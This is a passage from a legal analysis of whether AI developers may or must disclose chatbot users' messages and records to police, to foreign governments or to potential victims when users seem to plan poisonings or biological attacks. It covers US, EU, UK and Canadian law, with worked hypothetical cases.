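The Act also provides a modest check on mistakes. Every year the Attorney General must tell the judiciary committees of Congress how many accounts were the subject of emergency disclosures to the Justice Department, and summarise the basis for those disclosures where the investigation was closed without charges. The requirement does not cover reports that go only to local police.

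### Records, other companies and foreign governments

The rules are looser for account records. A developer may give them to "any person other than a governmental entity" for any reason, but it still needs an exception to give them to the government. One such exception covers emergencies, much like the one for messages. A developer could therefore tell a competitor who the packing-plant man is, but not what he wrote. It could tell the police either of these things only if an exception applied.

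The line between a record and content is not always clear. The Act treats any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication as content. A note that an account triggered the biological weapons classifier reveals something about what the user wrote, so a court might treat it as content. A list of names is a record, but adding the heading "banned for asking about biological weapons" may make it content.

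The same difficulty affects intelligence sharing. A quoted prompt is still content even if the developer removes the user's name. A count of how many people tried to disguise weapons questions as coursework is much safer to share because it does not reveal what any particular user wrote.

The Act's ban on disclosing messages applies to any recipient, including foreign police. The emergency exception doesn't appear to cover them, because it allows disclosure only to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as a federal, state or local body in the United States. Another exception lets a developer comply with an order from a foreign government that has a suitable agreement with the United States, but it doesn't cover a referral that the developer initiates. The ban on giving records to the government uses the same definition and so covers only American bodies, which means a developer can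 probably send records directly to foreign police.

| Recipient | Messages | Account records |
|---|---|---|
| US police or a federal agency | In an emergency, or under another exception such as consent | In an emergency, or under another exception such as consent |
| Foreign government | With consent, or under an order covered by an agreement with the United States | Probably allowed |
| Another AI developer | With consent, or to protect the developer's own rights or property | Allowed |
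| The intended victim | Only with consent in most cases | Allowed |

The obvious way to get a user's messages to a foreign government is to give them to the FBI and let it pass them on. OpenAI did this with the Brazilian farmer, and Anthropic did it with the South Korean user who threatened its headquarters. This works if the FBI acts quickly and is willing to help the other country.

### Three cases

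These cases assume that the Act covers the chatbot. If it doesn't, only state law and the developer's own promises restrict the disclosures below.

If a user writes that he has made a toxin and will release it at a railway station the next morning, the emergency exceptions allow the developer to give the police or the FBI his account details, the messages about the plan and the model's replies. The developer does not have to prove that the toxin exists, as long as it honestly believes that people are in danger.

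The emergency exception does not allow the developer to send those messages to the railway company, because the company is not a governmental entity. The developer could give the company his name, but a warning would mean little without some account of what he had said, which the police would have to pass on. The same limit applies when a user threatens someone. OpenAI could have given Jane Doe her stalker's account details, but this exception would not have let it show her his chats.

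If the station is in Toronto, the developer may tell the FBI everything and can probably give the man's records directly to the Canadian police. Sending his messages directly to the Canadian police would be legally doubtful, but a developer that couldn't reach the FBI in time should do it anyway, because preventing a poisoning matters much more than avoiding a possible lawsuit.

Suppose a user spends months asking how to grow a pathogen in quantity, but mentions no victim or grudge and doesn't say where he works. The pattern is worrying, but the developer would struggle to identify an emergency. It found the messages by looking for them, and they don't show a crime. The user's consent through the developer's terms is therefore the only plausible basis for giving US authorities his messages or his name.

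The developer can't easily avoid the problem by suggesting that the police get a warrant, because it would have to identify the account, which discloses a record. It may, however, give the user's records to another developer, close or restrict the account, or ask him to prove that he works in a laboratory. If he then says that he wants to hurt people and has ordered equipment under a false name, the emergency exception becomes much easier to use.

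Uncomfortably, the law most clearly permits the developer to tell the police when the police have little time left to act. The case for reporting the man from the packing plant is slightly stronger, because he said his managers deserved to be ill. But two evenings of questions with no sign of a purchase would probably not amount to an emergency.

**A foreign scientist on a state grant.** A virologist at a government institute abroad uses a reseller's account to plan experiments that might make a virus spread more easily. Her government is paying for the work and presumably knows about it, so the developer's report would probably go to a US intelligence agency.

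The agency, like the police, is a governmental entity, and the Act's ban makes no exception for foreign users. The scientist has revealed no emergency, and her work may be legal where she lives. Consent is the most promising basis for disclosing her messages, but she may never have seen the developer's terms. The reseller accepted them and, as the subscriber, may have been able to consent to the disclosure, though she would not expect this.

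The developer could also rely on its own rights to share messages that show how the reseller evades the developer's regional limits with the companies that carry the reseller's traffic. Those rights would not justify handing over the user's experimental plans, because the companies can block the traffic without reading about the virus.

Giving the agency a general finding is safer, for instance that state institutes in a certain region are using American models to study how viruses spread. The finding should not quote her prompts or describe one laboratory's plans so closely that it effectively discloses them. An analyst would learn less from a general finding, but might still learn which programmes deserve attention.

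### State law, promises and mistaken reports

State law can restrict a developer further, and California's matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act requires the state's agencies to get a warrant before they compel a company to hand over messages. Companies may still volunteer messages when other laws allow it, but an agency that receives them must generally destroy them within 90 days unless it gets consent or a court order to keep them. Ninety days is enough time to investigate a man who says he has a rifle, but it could be too short for a biological plot that takes a year, so the police would need to seek a court order early.

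California's constitution also protects privacy against intrusion by private companies. A court would weigh the seriousness of the disclosure against the reason for it, and evidence of a planned poisoning is a very strong reason. A report based only on a user's interest in dangerous viruses would be harder to defend.

Companies can also limit themselves by what they promise. OpenAI says that it discloses content in response to a law enforcement request only if it receives a valid warrant or equivalent, according to Pfefferkorn. That promise covers only requests, but a user who knows of it may be surprised that OpenAI also contacts the police unprompted. If a company breaks a promise about privacy, users may sue for breach of contract, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against it for deceiving consumers.

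A user can sue a developer that knowingly discloses his data in violation of the Stored Communications Act. A user entitled to damages receives at least $1,000, and a court can add punitive damages if the violation was wilful. Relying in good faith on a court order or a permission in a statute is a complete defence. A developer that volunteers a report has no court order, so it would have to show that it honestly believed an exception applied.

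In practice, a developer probably faces little legal risk from a mistaken report. The user may never learn of it, because the Act doesn't require anyone to tell him about a voluntary disclosure. If he sues because he lost his job after officers came to his workplace, the developer can respond that the officers decided how to investigate. He could also sue for defamation, but states generally give some protection to people who make honest reports to the police.

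Failing to report may be riskier than reporting, as the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits suggest. A developer sued for not reporting may not be able to rely on Section 230, the federal law that generally shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) quotes Jennifer Granick, a surveillance lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, who expects more litigation over companies' responsibility to report.

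A developer can protect itself against lawsuits over reporting a user or failing to report one by keeping a dated note of what the reviewer read, whether she thought anyone was in danger, and why a report could or could not wait.

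## Does the Fourth Amendment limit reports and police use of chat records?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. The amendment doesn't stop a developer from reading its users' chats and reporting a user on its own initiative. However, it can limit how much of the developer's material police may read without a warrant, and it applies to a developer that searches on the government's behalf.

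If police break these rules, a court may exclude the evidence from a criminal trial. The police can still use what they learned to find a toxin or warn a victim, so the usual consequence of a mistake in a biological case is a lost conviction.

### What police may read without a warrant

In the leading case, *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder hidden in a tube, and called the Drug Enforcement Administration. An agent took the bags out again and tested a trace of the powder, which was cocaine. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't cover the employees' search because they were not acting for the government. The agent could look at what they had already found, and his test was lawful because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

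A referral works in much the same way. If a reviewer has read the packing-plant man's messages from both evenings, police may read them too. But if the developer also sends a year of his other chats that nobody has opened, reading those would be a new search that requires a warrant. A judge might refuse to issue one because nothing suggests the other chats contain evidence of a crime.

The law is less clear on what police may read when only software has examined the material. Courts have mostly addressed this in cases about child abuse images. Online services find known images by computing a digital fingerprint of each file, called a hash, and comparing it with a list of hashes of known images. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, where an analyst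 opened it and all four attachments.

A federal appeals court held that the center was part of the government or acting as its agent, and that its analyst had gone further than AOL, which had not opened the email. Ackerman still lost, because the courts decided the analyst had acted in good faith. If Congress created a similar clearinghouse for biological threats, its staff would probably face the same limits as the police.

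Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open files that software has matched but no employee has viewed. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit allowed a detective to open two such files without a warrant because a hash match made it virtually certain what they showed. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google had reported four matched images without anyone looking at Wilson's copies. The Ninth Circuit excluded the evidence because the officer who opened them learned more than Google had told him.

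Even the Sixth Circuit's reasoning would not help police much with chats flagged by a biology classifier. A hash match shows that a file is a copy of one somebody has already examined, whereas a classifier's score is only an estimate of what a new conversation is about, and it is often wrong. If OpenAI sent police a chat that its classifier had flagged but no employee had read, the police would be wise to get a warrant before opening it.

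A language model that reads a whole conversation and writes a summary is harder to classify. The summary gives the developer far more information than a score would, but no person has read the chat. A court could reasonably decide either way. The developer can avoid the problem by having a reviewer read every message it plans to send to the authorities and record which ones she read.

### When a developer becomes the government's agent

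A company's search counts as the government's if the government is sufficiently involved in it. The main authority is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal rules required railroads to test employees' blood and urine after serious accidents, and allowed them to test breath and urine in some other situations. The Supreme Court held that even the optional tests were subject to the Fourth Amendment, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them, made clear that it wanted them done, and claimed a right to see the results.

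A developer that scans chats for its own reasons is very unlikely to count as a government agent. OpenAI and Anthropic don't want their models to help poison anyone, and an attack planned with one would badly damage the company. Courts have accepted similar reasons in child abuse cases, even when the company knew that its reports would go to the police. Ordinary contact with an agency, such as a general briefing on biological threats, probably wouldn't change this.

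The legal position is very different if an FBI agent asks a developer to find everyone who has discussed a particular toxin. A developer that agrees is searching on the FBI's behalf, even if nobody forced it to help. The developer may also have its own reasons to search, which would give prosecutors an argument, but the government would still have started the search.

The same problem can arise after a proper referral. Suppose the police read the packing-plant man's two conversations and ask the reviewer whether he has written anything else about his managers. If she searches the rest of his account to answer them, a court could treat her search as a police search. She would do better to finish her own investigation before calling the police, and then let them seek a warrant for anything more, though they can act without one in a real emergency.

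A statute could make developers government agents if it required them to search users' chats. Existing law requires online services to report child abuse material they find, but not to look for it. The Sixth Circuit relied on this distinction in *Miller* when it held that Google's scanning was a private search. If Congress required developers only to report biological plots they discovered, their scanning would probably remain private too.

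A law that required developers to scan every chat for biological misuse would be much more like the railway rules. A law that only encouraged scanning might be too, if it also gave agencies a right to the results. The government would then have to justify searching millions of people it had no reason to suspect. Such a law could therefore make evidence harder to use than if Congress had left scanning to the companies.

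The government could defend compulsory scanning by citing the railway tests, which the Supreme Court upheld even though inspectors had neither warrants nor suspicion of individual employees. But the Court did so because the tests were meant to prevent accidents, not to help prosecutors. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), it refused to extend this reasoning to a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to the police. Compulsory scanning that blocked dangerous answers might survive as a safety measure, but scanning would be much harder to defend if its main purpose were to send users' names to the police.

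### Are chats private under the Constitution?

Police need a warrant to obtain chats from a developer only if the user has a reasonable expectation of privacy in them or a statute requires one. The main argument against such an expectation is the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. In a 1976 case, also called *United States v. Miller*, the Court held that the Constitution did not protect the privacy of customers' cheques and deposit slips kept by their bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held the same for the numbers customers dialled through a telephone company.

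If this doctrine applied in full to chatbots, a user would lose protection for almost everything he typed. But the Court limited it in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where police had obtained a robbery suspect's phone location records from a wireless carrier without a warrant. The Court held that obtaining seven days of records was a search, because the records revealed far more about his life than a bank slip would and he had not really chosen to share them, since a phone creates them automatically.

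The Court went further on 29 June 2026, in a case that began with a robbery in 2019. An armed man took $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia, and witnesses said he had seemed to be talking on a phone. Police had no suspect, so they got a warrant requiring Google to search its location data for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google found 19 devices. Police narrowed these to nine and then to three, and Google named the owners of those three, including Okello Chatrie.

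In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the government conducted a search when it obtained Chatrie's location data, even though the data covered only two hours. The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's Location History service. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the majority that people don't give up their privacy merely by doing ordinary things on their phones. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

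Much of the reasoning in *Chatrie* applies to chatbots, though the decision doesn't mention them. Kagan compared location records to a personal journal, and to emails and photographs that users regard as their own even when Google stores them. A chat often resembles a journal more than location records do. But the Florida woman who called Claude her diary can't use *Chatrie* to challenge Anthropic's referral if the company made it unprompted, because the decision concerns information that the government demands.

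Chat users can also cite *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which the Sixth Circuit required a warrant for the contents of emails held by a provider. Suarez and Mieczkowski argue in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) that lawyers need both *Warshak* and *Chatrie*. *Chatrie* weakens the claim that users give up their privacy by sharing data with a company, but it concerns location data, while *Warshak* protects what people write.

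There are still respectable arguments against Fourth Amendment protection for chat records. One is that the developer is a party to the conversation, an argument that also arises under the Stored Communications Act. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that Google search histories still fall squarely within the third-party doctrine. Pennsylvania's highest court had already held that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, according to Fallon. A judge who thinks of a chatbot as a better search engine might apply the same reasoning to chat records.

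A developer's terms could also weaken its users' claims. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued a woman suing it had accepted terms under which prompts may be disclosed to third parties. Prosecutors could quote this argument in a later case. Lawyers on the panel described by Perkins Coie warned that a user's claim might also be weaker if other companies' plug-ins or agents handled the data.

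In May 2026, before *Chatrie*, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* found no federal decision on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. After *Chatrie*, courts will probably protect those histories, because it would be strange to protect two hours of someone's movements but not months of their private thoughts. Names and payment details are more like bank records, so police can probably still get them without a warrant.

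Federal investigators already seek warrants for chats. Pfefferkorn notes that the FBI served one on xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, for a known suspect's prompts. Suarez and Mieczkowski report that in June 2026 a Manhattan judge refused to block a warrant for a securities-fraud defendant's ChatGPT records. A legal right to privacy would therefore not keep a suspected poisoner's chats from the police for long if they had good evidence against him.

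Foreign scientists working abroad probably have no Fourth Amendment rights in their chats. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover American agents' search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. The same reasoning may well apply to a foreign virologist's chats, even if they are stored on a server in California. Her main protection under US law would then be the Stored Communications Act.

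### Searching for a user by what he asked

A reverse warrant requires a company to find the people connected to a piece of evidence, whereas police usually start with a suspect and then look for evidence. The warrant in *Chatrie* started with a place and a time, and others have started with search terms. After a suspected arson in Colorado, police asked Google to identify everyone who had searched for any of nine versions of the burned house's address during a 15-day period, according to Microsoft's (2026) Supreme Court brief in *Chatrie*.

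In September 2025, federal agents obtained what may be the first such warrant for a chatbot. They were investigating child abuse websites and knew an administrator only by his username. He had told an undercover agent about some of his exchanges with ChatGPT, which were unrelated to the crime. In one, he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. The agents' affidavit described two prompts and ChatGPT's answers, and the warrant required OpenAI to identify the user whose chats matched them.

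Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers this request properly narrow. The agents had strong evidence against one person, and the answers were so long and distinctive that they were very unlikely to match a second user. OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet. The government has arrested a suspect, but it is unclear whether it identified him from OpenAI's data.

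A similar warrant could be reasonable in a biological case. Suppose someone mails a toxin to an official with a letter that a chatbot appears to have written. Police could ask the developer which account received that exact text. They would be investigating a crime that had already happened, and the match would point to one user or very few.

A request for everyone who had asked about anthrax in the past year would be quite different, because it would cover students, vaccine researchers and people who had just watched a documentary. Under the Fourth Amendment, a warrant must describe what police may search, and police must have probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. These rules are meant to prevent general warrants, which let officers search widely in the hope of finding something. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit held that a geofence warrant, the kind police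 used in *Chatrie*, was a general warrant.

Microsoft argued that police should need probable cause for each person whose private information a reverse warrant would expose. A warrant for everyone who asked a chatbot about anthrax would fail that test, because asking about anthrax is weak evidence of a crime. The government argued in *Chatrie* that police needed only probable cause to believe that Google held information that would help solve the crime. If courts accept this, police could search many innocent people's chats whenever an attacker had probably used a chatbot. The Supreme Court has not chosen between these views.

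Even the government's argument depends on there being a crime to solve. If police asked for a list of people interested in anthrax in case one of them was planning an attack, they would have no particular crime to investigate. A judge should refuse that request no matter how dangerous the pathogen is.

An unexplained outbreak is the hardest case. If a rare pathogen made people ill in one town, police might ask an AI developer which local users had inquired about it in the month before anyone fell sick. The list could be short, and police could have a very good reason for wanting it, but everyone on it might be innocent, such as a nurse and two biology students. Limiting the request to the weeks before the news broke would at least exclude people who inquired only because the news frightened them.

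Police could ask for the list without names and then choose whom to identify, as they did with Google. But Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, concurring in *Chatrie*, objected that officers had made those choices without a judge. The officers at first wanted more data on all 19 devices and narrowed their request only because Google insisted. In the outbreak case, police should have to return to the judge and explain why they want a particular person's name.

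If the attacker might strike again within hours, police may not have to wait for a warrant. The majority in *Chatrie* wrote that its decision did not cast doubt on warrantless geofence searches in genuine emergencies. A court would probably treat chat records the same way.

Requests for chats also raise a free-speech problem. In the Colorado arson case, the state's supreme court held that judges must examine warrants for search histories with "scrupulous exactitude" because searching for information is a form of expression. Virologists who already worry about referrals would have another reason to stop asking questions if police could request their chats.

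Developers already have something close to such a list, because their classifiers flag accounts for biology. Police could ask for every account flagged in the past year, and the developer might be able to produce the list within minutes. Because the classifiers flag so many students and scientists, a judge should require more than a flag before letting police see a user's name.

OpenAI's policy requires police requests to unambiguously identify the accounts they seek. This gives the company grounds to resist a request that doesn't, but a judge could still order it to comply. Google had a similar problem with geofence warrants, which rose from 982 in 2018 to more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved users' location histories onto their own devices, and it says it can no longer answer those warrants. A developer could likewise store chats on users' devices, but its reviewers would then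 find it harder to spot a user who had spent months planning an attack.

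## What do European, British and Canadian laws allow?

In the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada, a developer can lawfully report a user who seems about to poison someone. EU law probably also requires the report, perhaps even when the attack is months away, but the duty depends on whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. The UK requires reports about terrorism. Canada has no general duty to report, though the federal Bill C-34 proposes one.

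### The legal basis for a voluntary report in the EU

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person. It applies to American companies that offer services to people in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic both operate there through Irish subsidiaries. A company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, including scanning messages, having a reviewer read them, and sending them to the police, though the same basis may serve for all three.

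Consent is a poor legal basis for reporting a user under the GDPR, because it must be specific and freely given, and the user can withdraw it at any time. A paragraph in the terms of service, which might be just enough under US law, would almost certainly not meet these requirements.

A company may also use personal data when this is necessary to protect somebody's vital interests, chiefly their life. This ground fits a case in which a user has a toxin and seems about to poison a particular person. It doesn't justify monitoring all users in case one of them is planning a poisoning. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a social network could not rely on vital interests to process its users' data in an abstract, preventive way.

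For less urgent cases, a developer would probably rely on legitimate interests. It would have to show that the disclosure serves a legitimate interest and is necessary, and that the user's rights don't outweigh that interest. According to ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, Recital 50 in the GDPR's preamble treats "indicating possible criminal acts or threats to public security" to a competent authority as a legitimate interest of the company. The recital makes an exception for information that the company has a binding duty to keep secret, which might apply to a developer that has promised confidentiality to a hospital or law firm.

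But in the *Meta* judgment, the Court held that sharing information with the police to prevent and prosecute crime was in principle not a legitimate interest of a private company like Meta, because it was unrelated to the company's business. Clifford Chance's *European Court of Justice in Facebook Ruling Clarifies Interplay* (2023) describes the ruling as a challenge to companies that rely on legitimate interests for such disclosures.

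The recital and the judgment can be reconciled, though not perfectly. The recital is about individual cases, whereas Meta was defending a general practice of collecting data about its users. A developer also has a commercial reason to stop people from using its product to make a poison. It is therefore probably lawful for a developer to make a single referral based on what one user wrote, but probably not to have a standing arrangement to send the police everyone whom a biology classifier flags.

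The safest basis for reporting a user is a legal obligation. It has to come from EU law or the law of a member state, so a duty under American law wouldn't count.

### Sensitive details and foreign police

People tell chatbots about their depression, religion and politics. The GDPR prohibits companies from using such information unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The exception for vital interests applies only if the user is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent", so it does not cover a would-be poisoner who is able to consent but refuses.

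The remaining exceptions are in other laws, chiefly for reasons of substantial public interest. Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 lets companies reuse personal data, including sensitive data, when this is necessary and proportionate to prevent or detect a crime. The Act matters well beyond Ireland because of the developers' Irish subsidiaries. A reviewer should still remove details the police don't need, such as a user's diabetes, but keep those that show a motive, such as the user's beliefs if he wants to poison members of a religion he despises.

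The GDPR also allows private companies to use data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law permits it. It is unclear whether a reviewer's unproved suspicion counts as data about an offence. If it does, a developer would need a specific law allowing it to report the user or keep a list of suspected poisoners.

Sending data to police outside the EU requires a further justification. The European Commission has approved transfers to many companies in the United States and Canada, but these approvals don't cover the police. The GDPR's vital-interests exception for transfers also applies only when the person whose data is sent can't consent. The best remaining ground is an important public interest recognised in EU or national law, and preventing a murder ought to qualify.

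If no other legal ground applies, a developer can sometimes make a one-off transfer of data abroad for its own compelling legitimate interests. It must then inform the data protection regulator and the user, and alerting the user could ruin an investigation. A developer will usually do better to call police in the EU and let them contact their foreign counterparts.

### The duty in the Digital Services Act

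The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online intermediaries. Under Article 18, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, any hosting service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned if it learns of information "giving rise to a suspicion" that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. It must also give them all the relevant information it has.

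Article 18 doesn't mention imminence. If the man from the packing plant lived in Germany and tried to order a dangerous culture under a false company name, a reviewer could reasonably suspect that a serious crime was likely, even if the man needed another six months to commit it. Article 18 seems to cover him and would oblige the company to act, while OpenAI's April 2026 wording on violence might not cover him.

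His first two evenings are harder to judge, because they justify a vague suspicion but it is a stretch to call a crime likely.

The duty applies to what a service already knows. The Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, and its preamble states that Article 18 is not a legal basis for profiling users to find possible criminals. Developers who scan chats therefore do so voluntarily, and Reed Smith's *Bridging frameworks* notes that the legal basis for voluntary detection will typically be legitimate interests. If a scan reveals a suspected plot, Article 18 applies even though the company was looking for it, whereas the US exception covers only messages found by accident.

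If Article 18 applies, it also solves most of the GDPR problem, because the developer can rely on a legal obligation as its basis for sharing the data. In 2025, the EU's data protection regulators consulted on draft guidelines on how the GDPR and the Digital Services Act interact. Lewis Silkin's *EDPB guidelines on the DSA-GDPR interplay* (2025) explains that a legal obligation can cover processing that is strictly necessary to meet an express duty in the Digital Services Act. The developer could send the user's messages that explain its suspicion, but not a year of unrelated chats.

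### Is a chatbot a hosting service?

All this depends on the definition of a hosting service, which was written with web hosts and social networks in mind. It covers services that store information "provided by, and at the request of" their users. ChatGPT stores what people type, but people don't usually use it to store information, so it may not fit the definition.

*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT qualifies anyway. Users expect to reopen and continue old conversations, which requires ChatGPT to keep their prompts, so they implicitly ask for storage by using it. The case is even clearer for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build from their own instructions and files and can share with others. Kaun (2026), who works for a campaign group that wants much tighter regulation, agrees in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent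 Attacks* that chatbots fit the definition neatly, but concedes that regulators have not treated them this way.

The main scholarly objection, which Lorente and Gardhouse attribute to Hacker and colleagues, is that the model produces the text and the user only requests it. This is a good argument about the model's answers but a much weaker one about the prompts, which users provide. In a suspected poisoning, the prompts are the most important evidence.

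On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a very large online search engine. The designation brings extra duties from January 2027, such as assessing risks to public security. It does not settle whether Article 18 applies to ChatGPT, because that article covers hosting services and lawyers disagree about whether a search engine is one.

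The designation also leaves unclear whether it covers ordinary chat. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) compares it to the designation of Snapchat, which the Commission applied to the social network but not to messaging. The ChatGPT designation may therefore not cover a user's question about a toxin if it doesn't trigger a web search.

The companies' documents give some hints about whether Article 18 applies to them. OpenAI's page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* includes a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16, which, like Article 18, applies to hosting services. OpenAI's transparency report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, custom GPTs and search, but its cover letter doesn't mention Article 18. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states only that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall within the Act, without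 identifying them.

Lorente and Gardhouse have the better argument about saved conversations, and a court would probably accept it. Their argument is weaker for chats that the user has asked the developer not to keep. OpenAI holds temporary chats for 30 days, but for its own purposes, so it is hard to say that it stores them at the user's request. Article 18 might therefore not require a developer to report an attacker who used temporary chats, although the developer could still do so voluntarily.

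Even for services that clearly host content, the duty is vague. The Commission consulted on Article 18 from November 2025 to January 2026, partly to find out which crimes each country thinks the article covers. The software industry group BSA (2026) asked for clearer guidance on which offences are covered, what triggers the duty and which authority to contact. The Commission published a summary of the replies in March but does not appear to have issued guidance since.

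In the meantime, a developer risks a larger fine for failing to report than for disclosing data unlawfully. Breaching the Digital Services Act can bring a fine of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, while the maximum for a serious breach of the GDPR is usually 4%. A cautious developer should assume that Article 18 covers saved chats and have a person read each flagged chat before reporting it. That would satisfy the duty without sending the police everything a classifier flags.

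### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since made voluntary reports easier. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a legal basis called recognised legitimate interests for a short list of purposes, including preventing or detecting crime and protecting national or public security. A company must still show that a disclosure is necessary, but it does not have to weigh the disclosure against the user's interests, because Parliament has already decided that these purposes are important enough.

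ICO's *Crime condition*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, notes that a company acting for public safety may be able to choose between the crime and security purposes. Either would probably cover a suspected biological plot. In the UK, the change removes most of the doubt that the *Meta* judgment created in the EU. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 also allows companies to use sensitive data and data about alleged offences to prevent a crime, if there is a substantial public interest and asking the user's permission would defeat the purpose.

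Under section 38B of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000, people commit an offence if they have information that they know or believe might materially help prevent an act of terrorism and, without reasonable excuse, don't tell the police as soon as reasonably practicable. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The duty applies to anyone, not just banks and other regulated businesses, so it could apply personally to a reviewer who reads chats.

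This duty is narrower than Article 18 because it covers only terrorism, which must aim to influence a government or intimidate the public, and must advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Section 38B therefore wouldn't apply to a man who wants to make his old managers ill because of a grudge. Where there is such a cause, the duty may be broader than Article 18, because the information only has to be potentially useful for preventing an attack, and the attack can be a long way off. It is uncertain how far the duty reaches a reviewer in San Francisco, though it would be much easier to enforce against one in London.

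### Canada

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), normally requires a company to get consent before disclosing personal information, but section 7(3) lists exceptions. Canadian courts apply PIPEDA to foreign companies that have a real and substantial connection to Canada, which a developer with many Canadian users would have.

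A company may report information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime, under Canadian or foreign law, that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit. It may also report information that it only suspects relates to national security. This lower standard suits some biological cases, such as a user trying to grow a pathogen that could cause an epidemic, which is an obvious national security concern. A developer would need firmer evidence to report a user who asks how to poison a husband, because that case doesn't obviously concern national security.

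PIPEDA also allows a company to tell anyone who needs the information because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security, which could include the intended victim. But the company must then inform the user in writing without delay, so this exception is a bad choice while the police are still looking for the user. The exceptions for crime and national security don't require this notice. If a user later asks what the company told the authorities, the company must consult the authorities before answering, and they can object on grounds such as national security or law enforcement.

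These rules may partly explain why OpenAI did not alert the authorities before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. If the company honestly saw no credible or imminent planning, it might have struggled to show reasonable grounds to believe that the teenager was about to commit a crime, or that there was an emergency. PIPEDA would have allowed a company that thought she was dangerous to report her, but a hesitant company could use the law as an excuse not to. That supports the British Columbia premier's request for a legal reporting threshold.

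PIPEDA does not require AI companies to report users. The law professor Emily Laidlaw notes in Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that each company sets its own policy. The government proposed a reporting requirement for online services in 2021 but dropped it after heavy criticism. A later online harms bill, which lapsed before the 2025 election, did not address the issue. Geist points out in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way* that the bill exempted private messages and did not generally require companies to search for harmful content.

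| | What a developer may report | What it must report | What the user must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A danger to life; probably a well-founded suspicion of a planned crime | A suspected crime that threatens life or safety, if the chatbot is a hosting service | In general terms, who may receive their data; the reasons for a ban, if the service is a host; more on request, unless national law allows secrecy |
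| United Kingdom | What is necessary to prevent crime or protect public security | Information that might help prevent terrorism | Much the same, except where telling the user would hinder the prevention of crime |
| Canada | A crime on reasonable grounds, a suspected threat to national security, or an emergency | Nothing in general | Written notice after an emergency disclosure; otherwise on request, unless the authorities object |

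In the EU, a hosting service that closes an account because of what the user wrote must give the user specific reasons, which could alert a suspect. The service doesn't have to say that it has called the police, but the user may guess. In the UK, a reviewer could commit a crime by warning a user if the reviewer knows that the police are planning a terrorism investigation and the warning is likely to harm it. In both places, a developer that thinks a user is dangerous should check with the police before closing the account.

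### A user in Germany, a developer in California and a target in Canada

Suppose a man in Munich tells a chatbot that he has made a toxin and will fly to Toronto next week to poison his former business partner. The chatbot's developer is based in California and serves Europe through an Irish subsidiary.

The developer should tell the German police first, because they can reach the suspect before he boards a plane. The GDPR allows the report, since a life is in danger. If the chatbot is a hosting service, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires the report, and Germany is the member state concerned because the suspect is there. If the developer couldn't tell which country he was in, it could report to the Irish police or to Europol, the EU's police agency. German criminal law also punishes people who learn of a credible murder plan and don't report it in time, though it is doubtful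 whether this would apply to a reviewer in California.

US law is the obstacle. If the Stored Communications Act covers the chatbot, the Act's emergency exception doesn't appear to allow disclosure to foreign police. The developer should call the FBI at once so that it can pass the man's messages to the German police, and should also call the German police directly if there is any risk that the FBI will be slow.

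The Canadian police could protect the business partner. PIPEDA may not apply to a German user's data, but if it does, it permits the report because the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that a crime is about to happen. The GDPR's public-interest ground should cover the transfer. Sending the messages to Canada raises the same problem under US law as sending them to Germany, so it would be best to send these through the FBI too.

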